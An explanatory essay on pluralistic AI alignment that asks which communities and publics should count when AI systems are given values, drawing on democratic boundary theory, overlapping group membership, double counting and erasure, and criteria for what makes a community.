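# Deciding which communities count when AI systems are given values: boundaries, overlapping membership and double counting

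## What it means to represent communities in an AI system's values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. Before offering one to the public, developers adjust it to follow instructions, decline certain requests and handle contested questions in a way people can accept. This is called alignment. People differ over what they can accept, and the usual training methods aim at something like an average preference. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that reflect differing human values and views instead of an average.

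Nobody can consult everyone, so much of this work represents people in groups, such as the Japanese, Catholics, or the members of an online forum. A community here means any set of people whom a developer treats as one unit when representing values or beliefs. Which sets should be treated this way is still an open question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, calls the question of whose values to use important and unaddressed. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that one cannot judge whether a system is aligned without saying for whom.

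### How human judgments reach a model

During its initial training, a model learns to predict a huge body of writing and picks up opinions from it before any developer asks for them. It tends to learn each answer to a question in rough proportion to how many people have given that answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model at this stage may loosely mirror the people who write on the internet. Some people write a great deal online and others nothing, so the model may represent groups unevenly before any developer has listed which ones to include.

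In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those scores, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone has to choose the raters and decide how to handle their disagreements. Pooling all the ratings into one score treats disagreement as noise. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats both decisions as design choices and compares models trained on feedback from different social groups. A developer could instead model each rater separately, without referring to groups. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that this may take a lot of data for each person, and the remedy they mention is to pool raters by a salient trait such as nationality, which reintroduces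 groups.

Developers also write principles down. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Staff train models to follow it and test whether they do. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and outsiders contribute through feedback forms, public criticism and organised consultations. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues went further in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), developing a process for including public input in the principles used in training.

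For one consultation, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between five and twenty prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants also scored separate criteria that an answer might meet. OpenAI describes a scale from −10 to 10, on which positive scores meant "do this", negative scores meant "avoid this", and scores further from zero meant the person cared more. A model that applied the existing Model Spec to the same answers agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Staff turned some of the disagreements into proposals, and an internal review adopted some of these and deferred or rejected others.

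OpenAI made at least two decisions about groups in this exercise. It required participants to be able to read English, which it acknowledges biased the selection. It also treated a thousand people from 19 countries as a single public when deciding how to change the document, because it looked for preferences that the whole crowd shared and left disagreements among participants for later research.

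Finally, researchers test finished models by giving them survey questions and comparing how the model's answers are spread over the options with how people's answers were. OpinionQA, a widely used test, takes its questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA uses surveys from many countries. The result can depend on whose answers the tester chooses for the comparison. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but exactly right about the population as a whole.

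All of these steps combine the views of many people, though few look like voting. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine views implicitly or indirectly. A developer can therefore determine how communities count without discussing it.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

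*Overton pluralism* means covering the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the streets, the model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for leaving them as they are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second criterion depends on which population the developer has in mind. A view that nearly every member of a small religious community holds may have too few adherents in the country as a whole to meet it.

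Under *steerable pluralism*, a user or developer specifies a value, a school of thought or a group, and the model answers faithfully from that perspective. For example, it might give priority to access for people with limited mobility and reason consistently from that priority. Someone must decide which perspectives are available. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels invite stereotypes and hide differences among the people they describe, and that it may be necessary to examine attributes in combination instead of one by one.

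*Distributional pluralism* means that a model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If half the residents want more car-free streets, 30 per cent want them with exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model should produce those answers in those proportions. Survey tests measure this form of pluralism most directly. Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of models of that period with those of people in Japan and the United States, and found that the models were generally further from both countries' answers after alignment training than before it. They also ask, but do not answer, whose distribution a general-purpose assistant should match.

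A developer therefore can't determine from any of the three forms which people to represent. Sorensen and colleagues say that they aimed to clarify what pluralism could mean and that they leave open to whom a system should be aligned.

### Which groups researchers have used

Wu and Bodhwani record how researchers have filled that gap. They keep the three forms and combine each of them with three kinds of "human reference", meaning the people whose judgments decide whether a model has succeeded. An aggregate population is a defined public that isn't broken down further, such as a whole national sample. The country and region category covers work that conditions on geography or compares places. A subgroup is a set of people defined by one or more social or demographic attributes, such as age or religion.

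Their survey covers 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 of them declared both a form of pluralism and a human reference grounded in evidence about actual people. Since one paper can test several things, the 29 papers produce 38 entries:

| Form of pluralism | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton (range of views) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable (named perspective) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
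| Distributional (shares of answers) | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| All forms | 7 | 17 | 14 |

Countries have the most entries, but only if one counts papers that had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Without those papers, countries fall to six entries, while subgroups keep all 14. Wu and Bodhwani also caution that only one coder classified the papers and that the counts describe their collection, not the whole field. The zeros in the top row are perhaps more informative. Work on the range of views has so far treated the public as a single group, and none of the eligible papers examined what range of views exists *within* a country or a subgroup and then checked whether a model covered it.

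Communities in the everyday sense hardly appear in the table, partly because of how Wu and Bodhwani coded the works. They left out work on communities, roles and invented personas unless it also tested against one of the three kinds of reference. This excluded five works, including a method that adapts a model to particular online communities and another that distinguishes viewpoints by role in healthcare. Wu and Bodhwani describe the exclusion as a coding choice and acknowledge that communities and roles can be social groups, so the table cannot show that researchers neglect communities. A larger set of 16 works specified a perspective or an objective but not which people would confirm that the model had got it right.

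*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) defends cultural communities as a useful middle level between one standard for everybody and a separate standard for each user. It cites evidence that people within a country agree substantially while countries differ from one another. This evidence is about countries, which are imperfect stand-ins for cultural communities because a country can contain several cultures and a culture can cross borders. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) notes a related weakness in methods built on demographic groups, which risk profiling and stereotyping because they assume that a group's members are alike.

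### One nurse and three questions

Which community a person is counted in depends on the list being used, even though her opinions stay the same. A list of countries would group a nurse who lives in Carmarthen, speaks Welsh at home and goes to Mass on Sundays with everyone else in the United Kingdom, including millions who speak no Welsh. A list of languages would group her with other Welsh speakers, most of whom are not Catholic, and a list of religions with Catholics in Manila and Kraków. A list of healthcare roles would group her with other nurses, who may have little in common outside work. She belongs to none of the 60 demographic groups in OpinionQA, because they divide up the population of the United States.

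Her case raises three questions that discussions of "whose values" tend to conflate. Who belongs to the public? Which groups within it count as distinct? How should one count a person who belongs to several groups?

The public consists of the people who get a say. Political theorists call the people entitled to a say in a decision the *demos*, and they call the problem of deciding who belongs to it the democratic boundary problem. The nurse could have taken part in OpenAI's consultation, which recruited in the United Kingdom, but a Welsh speaker in Patagonia who reads Spanish and no English could not have, although the consultation accepted reasons written in Welsh.

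Even when everyone agrees on who the public is, someone still has to decide which groups within it are distinct, which is called *individuation*. Suppose the public is every adult in Wales. Welsh speakers might be one community or several, since northern and southern speakers differ, and nurses might be a community or only an occupation. These decisions can affect the outcome. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when a system gives each component equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though no one has changed their mind.

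A developer could recognise Welsh speakers, Catholics and nurses as three groups within the Welsh public and still not know whether to count a Catholic nurse who speaks Welsh once, three times, or as a third of a person in each group.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides the problem differently, into standing (whose views enter), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers must decide all three at the outset. Participants in a consultation can debate who ought to take part, but somebody must first choose those participants. Baum notes that women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws on Baum in doubting that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual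 views into collective decisions, can settle such matters by itself. Standing corresponds to membership of the public, and counting a person with several memberships is a problem of aggregation. Individuation has no separate place in Baum's scheme because his units are individuals, but a developer who collects or combines views by group cannot avoid it.

Whether a person can be counted in more than one group depends on the kind of list. A *partition* puts each person in exactly one group, and grouping people by country of residence comes close to this. With *overlapping groups*, a person can be in several groups or in none, as in a list of Welsh speakers, Catholics and nurses. The standard formula for combining groups into a whole population assumes a partition, and Wu and Bodhwani warn against applying it unchanged to overlapping groups.

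Suppose a developer asks each group on the overlapping list for its position and then combines the positions, giving every group equal weight. This is *group-level aggregation*. The nurse helps shape three positions, while a Catholic shopkeeper on her street who speaks only English helps shape one. If she influences the result more than he does, and only because she belongs to more of the listed groups, this is *double counting*.

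The opposite failure is *erasure*, in which a person's view has no effect, either because they belong to no group on the list or because they are outvoted in every group they belong to. A neighbour who speaks no Welsh, has no religion and drives a bus belongs to no group on the list. The nurse belongs to three, but her view can still be erased if most Welsh speakers, most Catholics and most nurses reject it and each group reports only its majority position. Her view is then lost before the developer combines the groups' positions. This could happen even if every other Welsh-speaking Catholic nurse agreed with her.

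A partition, which puts each person in exactly one group, prevents double counting but not erasure. If the developer classifies a Welsh-speaking Catholic nurse by religion, the other Catholics may outvote her on a question about the Welsh language, because the Welsh speakers who would have sided with her are scattered across other groups.

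## Who belongs to the public at all

A developer can't count the groups in a public until someone has decided who belongs to it. OpenAI limited its consultation to people who could read English. Suppose the company put this rule to a vote. If only people who read English could vote, they would be deciding whether to admit everyone else, but opening the vote to everyone would already include the people the rule excludes. Holding an earlier vote on who could take part would raise the same problem, as would any vote before that.

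In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Robert Dahl raised the question of who belongs to the public and complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected it. Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in a 1983 essay. He argued that democracy is a method for a group to make decisions, so it cannot also determine who is in the group. In his view, democracy works only where people accept a boundary they have inherited.

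In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), Miller rejects two opposite conclusions drawn by people who think the boundary problem is insoluble. Some would keep existing states, since any other boundary would be just as arbitrary. Miller replies that redrawing a boundary can be an improvement, because new boundaries have sometimes produced working democracies where the old ones enclosed people who could not make decisions together. Others conclude that outsiders may challenge any boundary at any time. Miller objects that if every boundary is permanently in dispute, no group lasts long enough to make coherent decisions.

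### Whether democracy must be democratic all the way down

The regress depends on the assumption that a decision is democratic only if people also democratically chose the rules for making it, including who votes, and the rules for that choice, and so on. Under this assumption, no decision has ever been democratic, because nobody can complete an infinite series of votes. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) set out and reject the assumption in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*.

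Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson give three reasons for dropping the assumption. First, standard definitions of a democratic decision contain no such condition. Second, the assumption doesn't fit our judgments about cases. In one example, a monarch about to give up power decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal chance to argue and to vote. The people then debate some matter and reach a unanimous decision. That decision seems democratic, even if the people would have voted down the decree. Third, most of us believe that people ought to decide at least some things democratically, which would make no sense if democratic decisions were impossible. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson acknowledge that a determined opponent could say this third reason begs the question, but the monarch example doesn't depend on it.

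Their answer stops the regress without saying who should vote. The monarch could have given the vote to landowners alone, and it doesn't explain what would be wrong with that. Perhaps the meaning of the word "democracy" rules it out. Dahl pointed out that if any self-governing group could count as the demos, the Soviet Union would have been a democracy so long as the Politburo, its small ruling committee, voted internally, which looks absurd. But Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson doubt that the word's meaning excludes much more than such cases, because people who disagree about whether to include everyone affected by a law or everyone bound by it are not misusing the word.

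They think the reasons for valuing democracy are a better guide to who belongs. If democracy is valuable because people should influence the decisions that affect them, then the demos should contain the people whom a decision affects. Niko Kolodny instead values democracy as part of living together as equals. On his account, the demos should contain people who have social relations with one another, and nothing would be lost if Earthlings and Martians who never interact made their decisions separately. Someone who values elections only as a way to replace one governing elite with another would draw the boundary wherever it best served that purpose. Disputes about the boundary are therefore largely disputes about why democracy is worth having, and each of the main answers relies on some view about that.

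### Including everyone a decision affects

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Its defenders usually begin with cases of exclusion that seem plainly wrong. Before women could vote, parliaments passed laws that deeply affected women without consulting them. A government might build a nuclear power station near its border without giving the people on the other side a say.

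The principle covers far more people than these cases suggest, as Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article. Suppose a council is voting on a dam that would flood a neighbouring valley. Under a rule that includes only those *actually* affected, the valley's residents would be entitled to vote only if the council approved the dam. Nobody could draw up the electoral roll until after the vote, and the result might depend on who was on the roll. Goodin therefore included everyone whom a decision might possibly affect.

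Goodin then applied the same reasoning to the agenda. The council could have voted on a railway or a tax instead of a dam, so whoever chose the dam affected everyone with a stake in the alternatives. If they all have a claim, the principle comes close to what Goodin called "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided everywhere". He accepted this conclusion, but many others reject the principle because of it. Miller observes that philosophers who conclude that the demos should be global then concede that there is no way to achieve this.

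Even if the numbers were manageable, Miller thinks the principle lacks a convincing rationale. A vote might help people protect their interests, but a minority that gains the vote may change nothing and may even harden the majority against it. A vote is also sometimes the wrong way to protect an interest. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. A defender could instead say that imposing a decision on people who had no chance to argue about it is illegitimate, regardless of whether their arguments would have changed it. Miller replies that a person with interests at stake can usually demand only that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration, which they can do without giving that person a vote.

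Defenders have tried to narrow the principle in response. One proposal is that it applies only within existing rights, such as a university's right to choose its own staff. But Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, notes that although this rules out the candidates as decision-makers, it doesn't settle whether the whole department, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts should choose. The all-affected principle best fits a choice by the whole department, and it would be strange to insist that every department choose that way. Another proposal requires only that affected people have some *influence*, which a job candidate exerts by sending in a good application. Miller objects that this kind of influence is no longer participation in the decision.

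Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's suggestion is more promising. They would distribute power in proportion to people's stakes, so a person on another continent might have a very small share in a decision instead of a full vote or none. This would soften Goodin's conclusion considerably. But somebody would have to measure everyone's stakes, and people would disagree about who should do it. If Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson are right, this disagreement doesn't cause an infinite regress, but it does mean that drawing the boundary would still be political under this principle.

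### Including everyone a decision binds

The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone bound by a decision or authority. Dahl gave an early version of this principle too. "Bound" can mean legally required to obey or forced to obey, though in an ordinary state the two usually go together. Defenders of the principle appeal to personal autonomy, because laws backed by force shape a person's whole life and carry a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection against it. Like the all-affected principle, it rules out excluding women, but it gives job candidates no vote, because a selection committee doesn't govern them.

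Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a democratic state must justify its use of coercion to everyone it coerces, by letting them take part in the decision. He argued that this principle extends the demos beyond the state's residents, the group it seems to pick out, because border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens. The state uses or threatens force to keep people out, so it owes foreigners a part in deciding how it controls its border. Citizens and foreigners would have to run the border jointly, or citizens could run it alone under authority delegated by democratic institutions that represent a global public. Abizadeh concluded that in principle the demos has no outer boundary. Goodin later came to a similar view by another route, pointing out that states now make criminal laws, for example against terrorism and drug trafficking, that apply to people anywhere in the world.

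Miller replies that most of this subjection is hypothetical. Few people outside the United States know that they could face American charges for things they might do abroad, and the possibility doesn't affect how they live. He argues that people have a claim to be included when a body of law actually opens some options to them and closes others. Where states do reach too far beyond their borders, he thinks they should stop passing such laws and cooperate with other states rather than enlarge the electorate.

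This answers Goodin better than it answers Abizadeh, because a traveller whom guards turn back at a border has faced more than a hypothetical threat. Miller has argued separately that immigration controls are not coercive in the relevant sense, and his dispute with Abizadeh is largely about whether closing one option while leaving others open is coercion.

Valentini also questions the distinction between actual and hypothetical subjection. Anyone who steals in Britain is liable to punishment under British law, and anyone who steals in America is liable to punishment under American law. A law-abiding resident of Britain is very unlikely to do either. Yet everyone would call her subject to the British law, so the likelihood that she will break a law can't determine whether she is subject to it. If the relevant difference is that British law affects her life more, the all-subjected principle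 begins to look like a version of the all-affected principle.

Valentini also doubts that coercion generally gives people a right to take part in decisions. The owner of a flat may keep out an intruder without consulting him, and a teacher may set an exam without a vote of the class. A defender could answer that the owner's right is clear, whereas much legislation concerns rights that reasonable people dispute, and that anyone forced to respect a disputed right should help to define it. Valentini finds it hard to see how this preserves the autonomy of people who take part and lose, since they must still obey a law they think is mistaken. Participation may well express their equal standing and make them feel that the law is partly theirs. These are good reasons for it, but stability and the protection of basic rights may sometimes outweigh them.

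### Sharing a nationality or a culture

A third answer, which Valentini calls the affinity principle, is that the public should consist of people who share a nationality, a society or a culture. It would put a Welsh speaker in Patagonia in the same public as one in Carmarthen, although they live under different governments.

The best argument for it is practical. Miller says that a democracy needs solidarity among its members because it can't rely on force to make them obey. People comply with laws they dislike partly out of respect for fellow citizens who do the same. Solidarity also discourages a majority from imposing policies that a minority would find intolerable. Some theorists think almost any group can develop solidarity by cooperating over time, while others think its members must already share an identity. Miller suggests that which view is right may depend on how much people expect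 of a democracy. The more they hope citizens will reach decisions by listening to one another's reasons, the more they will look for an identity that citizens already share.

Critics respond that nations owe their membership to history, including much conquest and exclusion. If a nation was not founded democratically, it is unclear how belonging to it could make someone a legitimate voter. Valentini considers affinity irrelevant in principle, though it may be a rough sign of the trust and common interests that democratic institutions need to function. Affinity would then help predict where democracy will succeed, but it would not give anyone a right to a say. Miller could accept much of this, since he too says that democracy needs solidarity for empirical reasons and not by definition. A group of strangers that developed the same trust would then have as good a claim to form a demos as a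 nation does.

### Publics that change with every decision

A strict application of either the all-affected or the all-subjected principle would require a new demos for each decision, because different decisions affect or bind different people. Dahl and Whelan both noticed this problem, and Sarah Song developed the point in 2012. Dahl worried mainly about the burden on citizens, who would have little time for any one of so many units of government.

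A more serious objection is that a public of this kind could not govern itself. Suppose next-door neighbours belong to different publics for noise, parking, employment and tax. Each would live under somewhat different laws, and neither could assume the other had the same duties. The police would have to know which publics a person belonged to before they knew which rules to enforce. People who wanted to repeal a bad law might find that most of those who had passed it were no longer in the relevant public, and would struggle to hold anyone to account.

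Miller also argues from political equality, which requires that members have an equal opportunity to influence results. A single vote normally has winners and losers, but over a series of votes in a stable body, each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. Someone who votes with a different set of people each time has no such assurance. The argument fails if the same majority always wins, so Miller wants boundaries that enclose people whose interests overlap, including cultural ones.

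A global demos would at least be stable. Its critics doubt that citizens of a world government could learn enough about what it does to hold it accountable, and Song doubts that so many people would have enough solidarity.

AI developers are in an easier position in one respect, because two neighbours can be subject to different panels' decisions about two chatbots without becoming unsure what the law is. But a company that recruits a new panel for every revision of a model would still face Miller's argument about equality. Those who lost on the first revision would have no second chance, and nobody would serve long enough to correct a mistake.

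### Three variables instead of one

Miller thinks that much of the literature wrongly treats the boundary problem as a single question about who may vote. He separates three variables. The *domain* is the territory or people that decisions apply to, the *constituency* is the people who take part in making them, and the *scope* is the range of issues they may decide. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services, and nobody thinks this makes it undemocratic. Ideally the three match, so that the people who live in an area, and only they, decide the matters there that are properly theirs.

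If the three don't match, one can change any of them. When a city pollutes a river, people downstream could get a vote in the city's elections, the city could stop making decisions about the river, or a regional body could take over the issue. The all-affected principle draws attention only to the first remedy. Miller remarks that saying fishermen should have a voice in setting fishing quotas doesn't tell us whether a local, national or regional body should set them.

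The distinction is useful for a developer, even though Miller doesn't discuss AI. A company might consult people in one country about how its model should discuss alcohol, then release the model everywhere. It could widen the constituency by consulting people elsewhere. It could narrow the domain by applying the results only in the country where it asked. Or it could narrow the scope by removing the question from the consultation and letting each user choose a setting. Widening the constituency is the most obvious remedy for an unrepresentative consultation, but the other two don't require assembling a public of everyone the model might reach.

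Valentini goes further and denies that any general principle can settle who should decide. She separates this question from how people should decide, including whose interests they should consider, and from what they should decide. In her view, the all-affected principle often gives good advice about how to decide, which theorists mistake for an answer about who should decide. For her, who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice. People get to choose which charity receives their money because giving should be voluntary, whereas teachers set their courses' examinations because that tends to produce good examinations. Democracy is one arrangement among others, justified where it serves values such as equality, peace and respect for rights.

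Her main evidence comes from two votes in 2016. As an Italian citizen living in Britain, she could vote in neither the referendum on leaving the European Union nor the American presidential election. She thought the American result would affect her more, but her exclusion from the British vote troubled her more. The all-affected principle implies that the American exclusion should have troubled her more. Her attachment to Britain does not explain this well, because she had not minded being excluded from British general elections. She suggests two better explanations. The first is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while the United States could not have let the whole world vote. The second is that European residents had moved to Britain on certain terms, and the referendum allowed others to change those terms without them.

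One person's reactions are weak evidence, and Valentini offers hers as provisional. She also admits that the second explanation is open to challenge, since member states always had the right to leave the Union. Still, the cases show that considerations such as feasibility and broken expectations can bear on who should vote, though none of the three principles includes them. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson are more optimistic about deriving the boundary from the value of democracy, but they disagree with her less than it appears, because they accept that different accounts of that value lead to different boundaries. If democracy is valuable for several reasons at once, their method won't yield a single principle either.

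### AI companies and the people outside them

The case for a global public is unusually direct in AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Himmelreich points out that companies can easily transfer and sell software and data across the world, so the society living under AI is global. He sees this as one of several difficulties for proposals to involve more people in decisions about AI. Participation also takes time, money and connections, which the most marginalised people lack. The wider dispute remains open, and in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues argue that eight common reasons for scepticism about democratising AI are misconceptions.

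A company could answer the boundary problem by counting only its own staff as members of the demos. The argument for this is that members have equal rights, so inviting outsiders to try a product and comment on it does not make them members. Whether outsiders should have *equal* power with employees, in research teams and in the internal bodies that oversee the company's work on AI, then depends on four tests. Outsiders pass the first, because AI affects their interests. They do less well on solidarity, since employees have more of a common culture and common aims. They are also not subject to the company's authority, whereas employees must follow managers' instructions or risk their jobs. Finally, it is doubtful that giving outsiders equal power would improve decisions or teach them anything they could not learn in other ways. On this argument, the company may listen to outsiders and still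 keep the decisions for its staff.

This seems reasonable for choices about how to run a laboratory. It is harder to accept for people affected by a model they never use. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) gives many examples, including software that Dutch authorities used to detect fraud, a system that profiled job-seekers in Austria, and the use of AI in recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's benefits after fraud-detection software flags her claim. She didn't choose the software and can't switch to another. She isn't subject to the managers of the company that made it, but she is subject to the welfare office, which uses it to exercise legal power over her. The company's employees do have to obey those managers, but the software may never be used to assess any of them.

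The third test therefore gives different results depending on the decision. Employees have a good case for having a say in how the company treats its employees, but that doesn't by itself give them a stronger case than the woman for deciding what should count as a suspicious benefit claim. The argument for excluding her relies on who is subject to the company as a workplace, but this decision concerns people outside it.

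A defender of the company could reply that she should take her complaint to the government. Himmelreich argues that an AI system never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant powers. If an elected government runs the welfare office, she already has a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that officials in Dutch municipalities often developed such systems at their own discretion, without a policy decision by elected politicians, so citizens had no part in it. They agree that an order from an elected government would have made a difference, though the system could still be oppressive if nobody had listened to the groups it affected most. They also doubt Himmelreich's general claim, because social media networks and search engines have their reach only because of their algorithms.

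The woman's case thus supports public control of the rules that the software applies, which could be exercised through a legislature or a regulator. It doesn't show that she should have an equal vote in the company's research team. The argument for excluding outsiders from such votes holds, but only if the company is also subject to outside control. Otherwise, nobody could stop a workforce that unanimously favoured a harmful product.

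A rejected job applicant, by contrast, resembles Miller's candidates, who are owed fair consideration but not a place on the committee. For people who use a model, much depends on whether they have alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its developer gave it. If a user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket would. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, the refusal may well coerce her, and the people who chose the assistant's values are responsible. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that keeping several differently aligned systems available would remove much of the problem without a vote.

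That remedy works for people who choose their own software. It does nothing for the benefit claimant, and little for a job applicant if every employer has bought the same recruitment system. So the public a developer must answer to may depend less on the model itself than on where others use it and how easily people can avoid it.

Steingrüber and Baum also raise a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on who belongs to the public. Any democratic procedure for choosing an AI system's values has to start from rules, such as equal votes or an inclusive discussion, and some of the people the system affects may reasonably reject those rules. The example of the departing monarch suggests that the outcome could still be democratic, but it gives those people no reason to accept that outcome.

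### Groups within a settled public

Suppose a developer has decided that its public is every adult in the world. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* asks whether a vote on principles for AI should represent individuals or states. The public is the same either way, but if every state has an equal vote, a citizen of a very small country has far more influence than a citizen of India.

There are also reasons to recognise groups that are not states. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued in 1990 that a dominant group's experience easily passes for the neutral norm, so formally equal participation can leave other perspectives unheard. Young therefore wanted oppressed groups to have their own representation. Wielinga and Buijsman would use her account of oppression, which includes exploitation and powerlessness, to identify the groups that most need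 representation in decisions about AI. This helps to set priorities among groups once someone has distinguished them, but deciding whether two minorities with similar grievances are one group or two requires a separate criterion.

A developer also can't avoid deciding which communities count by treating the public as a single body of equal individuals. Miller's case for a stable demos depends on no majority always winning, and checking this requires knowing who keeps losing. Someone who divided Welsh voters by language might find a permanent minority on questions about schools and road signs, but might find none after dividing the same voters by occupation.

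## What makes a set of people a distinct community

Welsh voters can be divided by language, occupation or shoe size. Language seems a better basis for a community than shoe size, but it is harder to say why, or who should decide in less obvious cases. Theorists have proposed at least six tests: whether people identify with the group, whether other people place them in it, and whether its members share practices or institutions, values, standards of evidence, or an awareness of what the rest believe.

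### Identity and labels

In *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014), Young uses *aggregate* for any classification of people by an attribute, such as eye colour, make of car or street address. A *social group* consists of people who differ from at least one other group in their culture, practices or way of life, and who have an affinity with one another because of their similar experience. For Young, identity matters more than attributes. She notes that some people with fairly light skin identify as Black, and that identification with a social status and the history it has produced defines Black Americans as a group.

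She also distinguishes social groups from *associations* such as clubs, companies and churches. People set up and join associations, usually without thinking that membership makes them who they are. Nobody sets up a social group; people find that they already belong to one, though they may later leave it or change what belonging to it means.

If self-identification decides membership, a community includes everyone who claims to belong and no one else. Individuals classify themselves, although survey designers limit their options by choosing which boxes appear on the form. Under ascription, others decide who belongs. They include people regardless of how those people see themselves, and they miss anyone they overlook. Young gives the example of Vichy France, where some Jews had assimilated so fully that they had no specifically Jewish identity until others marked them as Jews and gave them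 a separate status. The power to ascribe membership belongs to whoever can attach consequences to a label, such as a government or an employer.

The better of these tests depends on the purpose. A list of the people French officials had marked as Jews would have shown who needed protection, but it would have been a poor guide to what they valued, because the officials had not classified them by their values.

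Young uses both tests, but Kuchem (2020) argues in *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* that her categories are arbitrary and inconsistent, and that she essentialises some groups by treating their members as if they had a common nature. He prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, which starts from people's sense of being a "we". The charge of essentialism looks weak, because Young says that members of a group have no common nature and that groups form and fade. Oxford University Press's *Key Thinker* also defends her against it, pointing to her later use of Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a series, a set of people in similar circumstances who may not think of themselves as a group.

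The objection that her list of oppressed groups is arbitrary is stronger. The list includes American Indians, old people and the working class, even though many pensioners feel no particular bond with other pensioners. Requiring members to feel a strong sense of "we" would make the list more consistent, but it would have excluded the assimilated French Jews until after their persecution began.

### Practices, values and evidence

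The easiest test to apply is whether people share an institution. A church or a trade union has members and officers, so a developer can ask the officers who belongs and what the group stands for. This gives the officers control over both answers. The test also leaves out people who follow the practices without joining, such as a Catholic who prays at home but appears in no parish's records, and whole populations that have never organised. Testing for the practice itself, such as speaking Welsh at home, would include some of these people, but someone must then decide how much Welsh is enough.

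A developer who wants to represent values might define a community by the values its members share. This definition can group vegetarians in Cardiff and Chennai who have never heard of each other, but it leaves out dissenters. If agreement with church doctrine defines the Catholic community, a woman who goes to Mass every Sunday but thinks the Church should ordain women is not part of it. Nor could a survey find that community divided over the doctrine, because anyone who disagrees has already been excluded. Whoever chooses the values and how much agreement to require therefore decides both who belongs and what the community thinks.

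People can share values and still disagree about what counts as a good reason to believe something. Two groups of parents may both put their children's health first, while one trusts clinical trials and the other trusts the accounts of families it knows. Sorting people by values would put both groups in one community, but sorting by standards of evidence would separate them into two *epistemic communities*. The term became well known through a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

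Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to that issue sets four conditions for an epistemic community, which Evergreen State College's *Epistemic Communities* reproduces. Members share principled beliefs that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and standards for weighing and validating knowledge. They also have a common policy enterprise, meaning they apply their professional skills to the same set of problems. These conditions fit climate scientists advising on a treaty better than they fit most of the people a developer might want to represent. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, defines epistemic communities as professional networks with authoritative, policy-relevant expertise, and observes that most research has narrowed the concept further, to groups of scientists.

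A developer could keep only Haas's condition about validating knowledge. That would admit a congregation that treats scripture as evidence, or patients who rely on one another's reports of side effects. Under this condition, members define the standards themselves, so existing members apply the test and can exclude someone by rejecting the kind of evidence she offers.

### Knowing what the others believe

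A shared belief may not unite people if they don't know that they share it. In *Prosocial Media*, a proposal for redesigning social media, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) therefore look for *common knowledge*, which the philosopher David Lewis and the economist Robert Aumann made precise. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If people from around the world all speak English but don't realise this about one another, they will struggle on in their own languages. Literal common knowledge is far too strict a requirement, so Weyl and colleagues use a standard approximation from game theory, in which people need only think it sufficiently probable that the others share the belief.

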